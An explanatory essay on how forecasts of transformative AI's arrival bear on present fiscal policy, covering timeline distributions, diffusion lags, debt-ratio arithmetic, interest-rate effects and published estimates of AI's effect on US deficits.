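# How beliefs about AI timelines relate to present-day policy views

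## What are AI timelines, and why would they bear on today's policy?

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is a probability distribution over dates, with some chance on next year, some on the 2040s and usually some on never. In conversation, people give only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A timeline is short if the person thinks transformative AI will more likely than not arrive within about ten years, and long if they expect it later or never.

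Much of the debate uses a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by the size of its effects, so one could come without the other. Neither term has a precise threshold. In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly prepare to walk through even if they can't name the step at which they entered it. For planning, he prefers a threshold based on consequences, such as AI having made half of all people permanently unemployable or having doubled the global rate of technological progress.

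### One median, two beliefs

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two advisers to a finance ministry, Ana and Ben, both give 2036 as their median. Behind that year they hold these beliefs:

| Transformative AI arrives | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 5% | 25% |
| 2031–2036 | 45% | 25% |
| 2037–2050 | 45% | 15% |
| after 2050, or never | 5% | 35% |

Although Ana and Ben have the same median estimate, Ben thinks an upheaval before the end of 2030 is five times as likely as Ana does. He also thinks it is seven times as likely that the economy will be much like today's when a 2050 bond matures. He therefore has more reason than Ana both to want an emergency plan and to keep the pension system in order.

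Real forecasters tend to resemble Ben. Daniel Kokotajlo, among the best-known believers in short timelines, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario whose title many readers took for a prediction. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own median, for transformative AI, is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

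Across all the questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

### Capability, diffusion and effects

A forecast date means little unless it specifies the event being forecast. An AI system may be able to do a job years before employers use it for that job, and the effects on growth, employment and safety each have their own timing. Diffusion is the stage between capability and these effects, when the technology spreads through firms and government.

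In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates these stages separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates a "diffusion gap", the wait until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. Medians do not strictly add up, but together these suggest that AI would be doing half of those jobs by the mid-2040s, a decade after the date that most people would quote as his timeline. He compares this with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI might spread faster because it can do the installation and staff training itself. Regulation might slow it down, and he attributes almost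 all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to this.

AI could become dangerous before it is widely used. Alexander's median estimate for the time from AGI to AI that clearly outdoes the top human geniuses in 90% of fields is four years, so he expects superhuman systems to exist before human-level ones have finished spreading through the economy. A finance minister and a safety regulator who both accepted his forecast would have to plan for different dates, because tax revenue depends on firms using AI at scale, whereas a system capable of serious harm could exist in one company's data centre.

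### What forecasters expect

Three forecasts come up repeatedly. The first is from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The second is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, gives the group's new numbers.

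The third is Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public. About 1,700 people have answered its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user opened six years ago (Anthony, 2020). Metaculus also has a harder question about a "general AI system", which, according to Longterm Wiki, must pass a very demanding Turing test, score highly on tests of academic knowledge and coding, and assemble a complicated model car.

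| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI, publicly announced | June 2028 (middle half of the forecast: November 2026 to March 2032) |
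| Anthony's site, October 2025 | "General AI system", including the robotics | June 2033 (middle half: October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 (middle half: 2039 to 2065) |

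Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the differences in the middle column. An AI company could have its automated researcher before any law firm or hospital had changed how it works. The expert panel's threshold covers every desk job in the economy, and the panellists were asked to predict when most of the panel would agree that AI had met it, which could be some time after AI did so.

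The 2050 figure applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, since each number is the median of a separate set of answers.) But the same experts expect large effects much sooner. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Many of them evidently think AI can transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, so 2050 is not the date when they expect the world to change.

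The AI Futures forecast has moved a lot in one year. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly again. The forecast jumped in November after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The estimate behind the new forecast was very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a true speed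 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

Others who follow the same evidence are less convinced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is substantial but below 50%. Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on benchmarks, which use tidy tasks that a machine can mark, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. But METR's estimate was about Anthropic, and Naam's data include little or nothing from that company, so they could both be right about the companies they describe.

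Faster forecasts have recently been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated its speed the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median expert expected the best AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. These results don't test forecasts for 2050 or forecasts about the diffusion of AI.

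The forecasts also don't all move together, so a quoted timeline needs a date. In 2024, the median forecast for weakly general AI on Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* was December 2026. It was October 2027 a year later and June 2028 by mid-2026, so it moved later during some of the same months in which the AI Futures forecasters were moving theirs earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that those forecasters had moved their timelines later over the course of 2025.

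Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. If a government believed them and slowed development in response, the forecasts would no longer apply.

### How "long" became short

The debate has shifted so far that someone who expects advanced AI in 2040 now counts as a sceptic, but would have counted as an enthusiast in 2016. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes this shift in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (*Rising Tide*, April 2025), whose subtitle says the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin because it could take decades. People with long timelines replied that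 there was no sign of it in the next 30 years or so, and that society should deal with the harms of existing systems. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

This changes what a long timeline can justify. Expecting nothing for 30 years was a reason to leave the subject alone, but expecting it in probably 15 years is not, if the preparations take ten. Toner's claim does not hold everywhere. One reader replied that timelines had shortened among the people she knows in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea of AI replacing them and said "not in our lifetimes". The expert panel's median of 2050 also suggests that some people still hold the old long view, though experts who see an 80% chance of AGI this century are not dismissing it as science fiction.

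### Why the date could matter

Many public policies, such as building railways, reforming pensions and funding basic research, cost money now and pay off over decades. If AI remakes the economy before the benefits arrive, they may be larger or smaller than planned, or may never come.

Ord works through a small case. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have any influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so even if the book would be worthless afterwards it keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. The reasoning extends to policy. Let V be what a policy is worth in an ordinary future, p the chance that transformative AI arrives before it pays off, and k the share of its value that survives the arrival. The expected value is then

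V × (1 − p + k × p).

For the book, p is 0.2 and k is 0. If a project pays off in 2050 and would be useless after transformative AI, Ana, with p at 0.95, should value it at 5% of V, and Ben, with p at 0.65, at 35%. A person's timeline determines p but not k, so people with identical timelines can still disagree about what a project is worth. Training for an occupation that AI takes over has a k near zero. A competent agency for testing dangerous AI systems may be worth more after transformative AI arrives, so its k could be above one. For public debt, even the direction of the effect is in dispute, since fast growth might make old borrowing easy to repay.

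A government that is uncertain about AI timelines can't simply assume the date it prefers. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may not agree until the event has happened. Ord recommends that governments hedge against early arrival. Among people who already work on AI risk, he thinks the neglected projects are those that need five years or more to produce results. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts much of this but still advises most people to concentrate on short timelines, because early arrival is riskier and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. This disagreement is about where effort does the most good, so agreeing on a forecast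 would not settle it.

People can reason from a timeline to a policy, asking what a government should borrow, build or regulate if transformative AI is probably ten years away. They also reason the other way, inferring someone's timeline from their policy stance (what they publicly support or oppose). But a legislator's vote for a 40-year infrastructure loan is not enough to infer their timeline, because they might expect no AI revolution, or might expect one to pay the loan off.

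Guesses about motive make the backward inference even less reliable. One reader of Toner's essay wrote that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have a strong incentive to add years to their AGI estimates, because a distant date lets them put off testing and regulation. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* was equally sure that the heads of AI companies have every reason to state timelines "as short as possible" to please investors. Amodei had said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

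## If transformative AI comes soon, does public debt still matter?

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from a Congressional Budget Office projection that US government debt held by the public will climb from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% three decades later. Allison Schrager, in *AI May Be the US Economy's Only Hope*, thinks that only a sudden jump in productivity could pay for both the debt and an ageing population, and many people hope AI will bring one. If they are right and the jump is ten years away, a government might reasonably put off tax rises and pension cuts that would turn out to be unnecessary.

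### The race between computing and Medicare

The economist Arnold Kling made an early version of this argument on the website Econlib (2003), describing the federal budget as a contest between Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, and Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65. If computing made the economy grow fast enough, tax revenue would keep up with Medicare's costs.

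Kling sorted the possible outcomes into a table of four cases, which he reprinted in Econlib's *The Looting Scenario* (2010). *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, replaces Moore's Law in the table with AGI, and Medicare reform with cuts to entitlements. Entitlements are programmes that pay benefits to everyone who qualifies, mainly Medicare and Social Security, the public pension.

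| | AGI fails | AGI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlements cut | "Low Gear": the budget holds, but growth stays low | "Capitalist Utopia": households are rich enough to pay for their own old age |
| Entitlements not cut | "Economic Implosion": taxes rise until the economy shrinks | "Affordable Welfare State": growth pays for the promised benefits |

Kling described the implosion as a spiral in which taxes on workers rise above any level a viable economy has sustained, so the most productive people emigrate or work off the books. The government then raises rates again on those who remain.

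A government has to decide whether to make cuts before it knows whether AGI will succeed. The cuts will prove unnecessary if AGI succeeds, but they prevent the worst outcome in the table if it fails. A short timeline makes success more likely, but ignoring the debt would be safe only if failure were very unlikely. Writing again on Econlib (2003) a few months later, Kling himself thought it safest to reform Social Security and Medicare in case the technology optimists were wrong.

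Arnold Kling's best-known statement of the argument came two years later in *Kurzweilomics* (2005), a response to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk by Kurzweil, the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. Kling applied a similar claim to the economy. If productivity had grown by 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow by 7% a year in the next decade and 14% in the one after, raising income per person from $35,000 to over $250,000 by 2025. Even with less growth than this, Kling argued, the economy would have won its race with Medicare if output per person grew more than fivefold by 2025. The debt would then "seem like a molehill by 2040", and the country would pay it off easily.

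People who quote Kling's molehill line often leave out the "if". In the same essay, he wrote that he was still uncomfortable watching the government pile up promises to future retirees. On Econlib in 2009, he listed ways the debt problem might end and gave "technology to the rescue", by which he meant nanotechnology, a 20% chance, adding that on some days he would say 50%. In 2010 he judged that the Singularity, Kurzweil's term for the point when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life, was "definitely behind schedule".

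### Growth the tax office can see

The economy did not pass Kling's test. FAI puts real GDP per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, which is 1.6 times as much. Even that increase is probably overstated, because the two figures appear to use the prices of different years. The original version of Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, the limit policymakers then assumed. But FAI finds that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

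These misses are evidence against the assumption that better technology leads to faster growth, since computers improved enormously over the same 20 years. When Kling's essay appeared, Barkley Rosser objected to this assumption in a comment on Econlib (2005), pointing out that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had barely changed. The misses don't refute today's AI forecasts, and Kurzweil maintains that AGI is still roughly on his original schedule.

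Kurzweil replies that the growth happened but GDP didn't measure it. A smartphone does things that no amount of money could have bought in 1965, yet it adds only its price of a few hundred dollars to GDP. He cites an estimate that Facebook earned about $8 billion in the US in 2015 while providing its users about $230 billion in benefits, if their time on the site is valued at the minimum wage.

If he is right, FAI points out, the growth won't help with the debt, because a government can't tax the pleasure people get from a free app. AI can help the budget only if its benefits take the form of taxable transactions. FAI therefore thinks that anyone who expects AGI to solve the fiscal problem must show both that the technology will keep improving and that people will pay for what it produces. It suggests that companies could turn some of the free benefit into taxable revenue by using personal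 data to charge each customer as much as they are willing to pay.

AI that does paid work would probably raise more tax revenue than a social network, because firms buy it to produce things they sell. But competition could pass much of the gain to customers as lower prices. If output rises while prices fall, tax receipts in dollars may grow much more slowly than the real economy. This matters because most government debt is a fixed number of dollars. AI might also reduce taxable work directly. FAI imagines a "leisure shock", in which entertainment becomes so good that people choose to work less. Such a shock could reduce tax revenue even if it made people happier. FAI cites research by Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that better video games have already led young men to work less.

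### The arithmetic of the debt ratio

Suppose the growth does arrive in taxable form. Its effect on the debt ratio then depends on three numbers: the interest rate on government debt (r), the growth rate of GDP (g) and the primary deficit, which is government spending minus revenue, leaving out interest payments. With the primary deficit measured as a share of GDP,

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit.

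Interest makes the debt larger and growth makes it smaller relative to the economy. Both rates must include inflation or both must exclude it. Take a government that starts with a debt ratio of 100% and runs a primary deficit of 3% of GDP for ten years:

| Interest rate (r) | Growth rate (g) | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 130% |
| 4% | 8% | about 94% |
| 8% | 8% | 130% |

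If growth doubles and the interest rate stays the same, the debt ratio falls and eventually settles at 81%, even though the government never balances its budget. If the interest rate doubles too, the ratio ends up exactly where slow growth would have left it. People who dismiss the debt because they expect AI to bring fast growth therefore need to forecast the gap between growth and the interest rate, not just growth. *Why I am not as pessimistic as Alex*, a 2004 Marginal Revolution post, accepted that the US could grow out of its debt if growth exceeded the interest rate, but called it irresponsible for a government to spend on that basis.

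Growth can also shrink the primary deficit if revenue rises faster than spending, which depends partly on politics. One of Kling's readers in 2005 thought government had shown it could grow as fast as the economy, so the debt might still look large in 2040. Tyler Cowen, whom Kling quoted on Econlib (2005), wondered if a technological bounty would lead to a much larger welfare state, like those of the Gulf monarchies.

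Some spending rises automatically with growth. Social Security ties a new retiree's pension to wages, so a boom that raises payroll tax receipts also raises later pensions. A reader of Kling's October 2003 Econlib post put the programme's projected 75-year shortfall at 1.9% of payroll and estimated that doubling wage growth from the expected 1.1% a year would still leave a shortfall of about 0.8%. By the same estimate, wage growth would have to more than triple to close the gap for good. The link between growth and spending is weaker for people already retired, whose benefits rise only with prices.

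Past income growth in the US offers some evidence on whether faster growth from AI would resolve public debt. Dynan and colleagues note that the median American's real income is more than 50% higher than it was half a century ago, yet there is little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits. They conclude that rising incomes do not generally solve budget problems.

### Why interest rates may rise with growth

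People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. They would rather spend some of the future income now, and a government that wants to borrow from them must offer a higher rate. Economists express this with the Ramsey relation, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation, and g is the real growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount a benefit simply because it comes later, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

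Suppose ρ is 1%, the population is constant, and consumption grows at the same rate as GDP. AI raises growth from 2% to 6%. If the government again starts at 100% with a primary deficit of 3%, and pays the new rate on all its debt at once, the results depend heavily on θ:

| θ | Interest rate at 2% growth | Interest rate at 6% growth | Debt ratio after ten years at 2% growth | Debt ratio after ten years at 6% growth |
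|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 130% | 110% |
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 142% | 141% |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 168% | 230% |

With θ at 1, the interest rate rises point for point with growth, and the boom makes almost no difference to the ratio. With θ at 2, the boom makes the debt much harder to carry unless the government uses its new revenue to cut the primary deficit. The CBO's working assumption is close to the middle row. According to Dynan and colleagues, the CBO expects an increase in productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount.

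Actual interest rates could be higher or lower than the Ramsey relation implies. The relation assumes that people foresee the growth and expect to share in it. If all the gains go to a small group of investors, or if most households don't believe the forecasts, saving may not fall as much. Dynan and colleagues add that an AI boom might attract foreign money to the US, which would hold rates down, or require so much investment in computing and power stations that rates would rise further. Nobody has observed an economy like the US growing at 6% a year for a decade because of AI, so any value of θ used for that case is an extrapolation.

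Bonds a government has already sold also give it some protection, because their interest rates are usually fixed until they mature. In the earlier case, growth and interest rates both jump from 4% to 8%. If a tenth of the old debt matures each year, and the government pays 8% only on the bonds that replace it and on new borrowing, the debt ratio after ten years is about 114% instead of 130%. The gain stops growing once the last old bond has matured, and the ratio then goes back to rising by three points a year.

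Interest rates could also rise well before growth does. Investors can demand higher rates as soon as they expect a boom, and companies building data centres compete for savings long before those data centres add to tax revenue. Suppose the rate on new bonds jumps to 8% at once while growth stays at 4% for another five years. With the same slow turnover of old debt, debt reaches 121% of GDP instead of 115%. That difference looks manageable, but the government's yearly interest bill rises to about 6.9% of GDP instead of 4.3%. If investors were right about the boom but expected it too early, the government would face its tightest budgets just before the boom arrived.

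### The cost of being wrong about the date

Suppose a finance minister is convinced that transformative AI will come soon, so she lets the primary deficit rise from 3% of GDP to 6% and plans to keep it there until the AI arrives. For simplicity, the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4% until then.

| Transformative AI arrives after | Debt ratio with a 3% primary deficit | Debt ratio with a 6% primary deficit | Extra debt |
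|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 109% | 118% | 9 points |
| 15 years | 145% | 190% | 45 points |

An error of 12 years in the date makes the extra debt five times as large. If the boom brings 8% growth while interest rates stay at 4% and the primary deficit returns to 3%, the debt ratio takes about 18 years to fall from 118% to 100%, and about 46 years to fall from 190%. If it brings 20% growth and interest rates somehow stay at 4%, even the larger debt is back to 100% within six years. If interest rates rise as much as growth, the ratio never falls without a smaller primary deficit. So she is betting on the size of the boom and the behaviour of lenders as well as on the date.

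Although the advisers Ana and Ben share a median of 2036, Ben should object to the plan more strongly. By the end of 2050, the plan would have run for 24 years and added 72 points to the debt ratio. Ana sees only a 5% chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived by then, while Ben sees a 35% chance.

Growth, and the tax revenue that comes with it, may also lag well behind AI's capabilities. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains the delay with "weak links", the tasks that still depend on humans. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a human still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. If AI did half the work in a job instantly and for free, a worker doing the other half could produce only twice as much, however much better the AI became. Growth can take off only once AI takes over the vast majority of these remaining tasks. Conversable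 Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that Jones accepts very rapid progress in AI. Someone who agrees with him could expect AGI in 2030 and still see no reason to count on extra tax revenue before the 2040s.

The minister would have to notice that the boom had failed to appear before she could change course. Kling asked his readers in 2005 how anyone would know that the economy was on the path to much higher growth until it was almost there. FAI tried to answer this with a simple statistical model fitted to US growth since late 2020. A single quarter of 10% annualised growth in 2026 or 2027, the sort of figure Elon Musk has predicted, would fall well outside the model's range, but a quarter of slightly more than 5%, in line with the 2027 forecast of an OpenAI employee known as Roon, would not. An ordinary good year would look much the same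 as the start of a moderate AI boom, and a minister with a budget to defend would be tempted to see the boom. Even if she saw her mistake, she would have to take back tax cuts or benefits that voters had come to rely on.

A cautious government can also be wrong. If it borrows less and AI arrives in three years, its citizens will have given up public services or tax cuts worth 9% of a year's GDP in order to owe slightly less once they are much richer. That loss is real, but it is limited by the short wait and falls on people who are about to become rich. If a government instead borrows heavily because it expects an AI boom, and the boom comes late or never, the debt must be repaid by taxpayers who are only a little better off than those who enjoyed the spending. Lenders may also lose confidence. At a debt ratio of 190%, if they asked for two extra percentage points of interest to cover the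 risk of default, the interest bill would eventually rise by nearly 4% of GDP a year.

### The case for borrowing more now

There is still a serious argument that a short timeline justifies more borrowing. If people in 2040 will be several times richer than people today, it seems odd to ask today's taxpayers to make sacrifices for them. Borrowing would let people today share in that wealth, and governments could spend the money on needs that might matter before transformative AI arrives, such as retraining workers or testing dangerous systems.

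Dynan and colleagues imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare over time. The planner might well want people to consume more now, especially if the benefit of an extra dollar falls quickly as people get richer (a high θ in the Ramsey relation). But a high θ also makes interest rates rise steeply with growth, so the moral case for borrowing is strongest when borrowing is most expensive. If the benefit of an extra dollar falls slowly, the planner might prefer to save more, to take advantage of the high returns on investment in a booming economy.

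Households that expect higher incomes, or that own shares that have soared on hopes about AI, may already be spending more without the government's help. If so, the economy may be saving too little even by the planner's standard. Dynan and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis can't determine whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

For the case to work, the gains must arrive before the debt becomes a burden, and they must be taxable. Future governments must tax them and keep spending from growing to match. Interest rates must also rise less than growth does, or at least rise late. None of these conditions is absurd, but even if each is likely, all five together may not be. If each had an independent 80% chance, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

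Some people with short timelines discount the debt because they think AI may kill everyone, in which case nobody would be left to collect it. This can't justify much borrowing either if lenders share the fear, because they would also care less about being repaid in the distant future, which amounts to a higher ρ, and would demand higher interest rates today.

A short timeline could be a reason to borrow less. If AI puts millions of people out of work in the early 2030s, the government will want to support them before the new tax revenue from AI comes in. That will be easier with debt at 109% of GDP than at 118%, and easier still if the government hasn't recently alarmed its lenders.

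The version of the case that needs the fewest assumptions is about the kind of debt rather than the amount. A government that expects a boom sooner than its lenders do can replace short-term borrowing with 30-year bonds while rates are low. If it sells a bond for $100 at 4% and market rates then jump to 8%, the bond's price falls to about $55, and the government can buy it back at that price or keep paying 4%. If the boom never comes, the government loses only any extra interest that long-term lenders charged. The trade pays off only if bond investors expect transformative AI later than the finance ministry does, and the ministry would need a reason to think its forecast was better than theirs.

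## How much of the debt could AI growth pay for?

If US GDP grows by 4% a year in dollar terms, debt of 100% of GDP stays at 100% as long as the deficit, including interest, is just under 4% of GDP. In its February baseline, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) projects deficits of 5.8% of GDP in 2026 and 6.7% in 2036. It projects that debt will reach 120% of GDP by 2036, above the record of 106% set in 1946. To keep debt near its present share of GDP, AI would have to reduce the 2036 deficit by roughly 3% of GDP, or about $1.3 trillion.

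The baseline already includes some growth from AI. According to Dynan and colleagues, the CBO expects that over the coming decade AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. The think tank Third Way describes an estimate in which AI raises GDP by 1.9% by 2035. Debt would then be about $435 billion lower than otherwise, and the yearly deficit would fall by only 0.3% of GDP. A boost of that size would cover about a tenth of the gap.

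### What a larger boom would do

In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, modelled a stronger boom. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), its economists took their assumptions from a survey of economists, technologists and others. In their scenario, productivity grows by 2.5% a year over the next five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, describes the 2.5% rate as the surveyed economists' median expectation for 2025 to 2030.

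If the economy stays at full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, and debt is 100.3% of GDP instead of 118%. If many people leave the workforce and the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, in line with current unemployment benefits, debt reaches about 108%. If it pays them $42,000 a year, the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112%.

Making the payments almost eight times as large adds only four points to the debt ratio. At that rate, the $5,500 payments add less than one point, so most of the gap between 100% and 108% must come from people no longer working and paying tax. Abandoning displaced workers who don't find new jobs would therefore save very little, although according to the headline of Angelo's article, AI could solve the debt crisis "only if Washington abandons displaced workers". In Axios's account, the debt ratio levels off because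 displaced workers find new jobs.

Published accounts of the Yale results also differ. Third Way puts the deficit reduction at 1.6% of GDP, or 0.8% if there are job losses and support for workers, whereas Axios's figures work out to 2.5% in the best case.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), models a broad productivity boom, a boom that disrupts the job market, a boom that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. A broad, once-in-a-generation boom would cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, leaving it at around 2%. That would be more than enough to lower the ratio of debt to GDP.

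However, Harris and colleagues find that five side effects of AI could cancel more than half of the gain. People might live longer and collect more benefits, displaced workers might need income support, and income might shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital. Interest rates might rise, and an AI arms race might push up defence spending. At most 2.5 points of the gain would then remain, which implies a deficit of over 4% of GDP. The debt ratio might still hold steady during the boom, but it would probably start rising again when growth slowed.

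Dynan and colleagues look much further ahead, to 2056. They add either 0.5 or 1 percentage point to yearly TFP growth, which the CBO expects to average 1.1%. After 30 years, the smaller boost makes the economy 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the larger boost makes it 35% larger.

| Model and scenario | Year | Without the extra AI growth | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, reported by Axios: full employment | 2035 | Debt 118% of GDP | 100% |
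| Yale: fewer workers, $5,500 support each | 2035 | Debt 118% | 108% |
| Yale: fewer workers, $42,000 support each | 2035 | Debt 118% | 112% |
| Harris and colleagues: broad boom | 2036 | Deficit 6–7% of GDP | About 2% |
| Harris and colleagues: boom with AI's side effects | 2036 | Deficit 6–7% | Over 4% |
| Dynan and colleagues: +0.5 points, gains spread evenly | 2056 | Debt 175% | 136% |
| Dynan and colleagues: +0.5 points, gains go to the richest fifth | 2056 | Debt 175% | 126% |
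| Dynan and colleagues: +1 point, gains go only to rich owners of capital | 2056 | Debt 175% | 126% |
| Dynan and colleagues: +1 point, gains go to the richest fifth as both wages and capital income | 2056 | Debt 175% | 81% |

Debt falls below its present level only in the last row, which Dynan and colleagues present as a variant of their fourth scenario. They don't assign probabilities to any of these outcomes.

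### Wages and profits

The last two rows have the same growth but end 45 points apart, because the US taxes wages more heavily than capital. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Companies pay 21% on their profits, and investors pay at most 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Many people also hold their shares in tax-advantaged retirement accounts.

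Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra capital income would be taxed at 15%. They assume that half of it will come from new investments that only just cover their cost of funding, taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28% once corporate and capital gains taxes are combined. The average is 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income. The even split and the allowance for evasion are rough assumptions, so the 45-point difference is also rough.

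Inequality alone improves the budget. When the richest fifth receive all the gains as the usual mix of wages and capital income, debt falls by 49 points instead of 39, because they pay higher tax rates. The budget worsens when income shifts from wages to capital, even if the same rich households receive it.

In a rapid-growth scenario that Yale published in July, GDP grows by 3.3% a year while workers' share of national income falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is then $216 billion higher, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year. Congress could collect more by raising taxes on capital. But higher rates would discourage some investment and drive some of it abroad, so revenue would rise by less than it would if investment stayed the same.

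### Workers, patients and lenders

Targeted support for displaced workers might be affordable. In Brookings' disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people are working by 2036 (Bove 2026, *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*). Paying 6 million people $42,000 a year would cost about $250 billion annually, or roughly 0.5% of GDP. The taxes lost from these workers would add to that cost.

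Support for everyone would cost far more. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 per person would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Their debt projections include neither a basic income nor the extra benefits that people without work would claim under existing law, so the projections with job losses are probably too optimistic.

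AI's effects on health could reduce or increase the deficit. AI might cut the cost of administration, which Bove puts at a quarter of spending in health programmes. But it might also help people live longer, and he reports that a highly disruptive scenario adds 3 million people of retirement age by 2036. An earlier paper, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), simulated AI's effects on death rates, the price of care and the demand for it. By 2044, these effects ranged from reducing the yearly deficit by 0.82% of GDP to increasing it by 1.63%.

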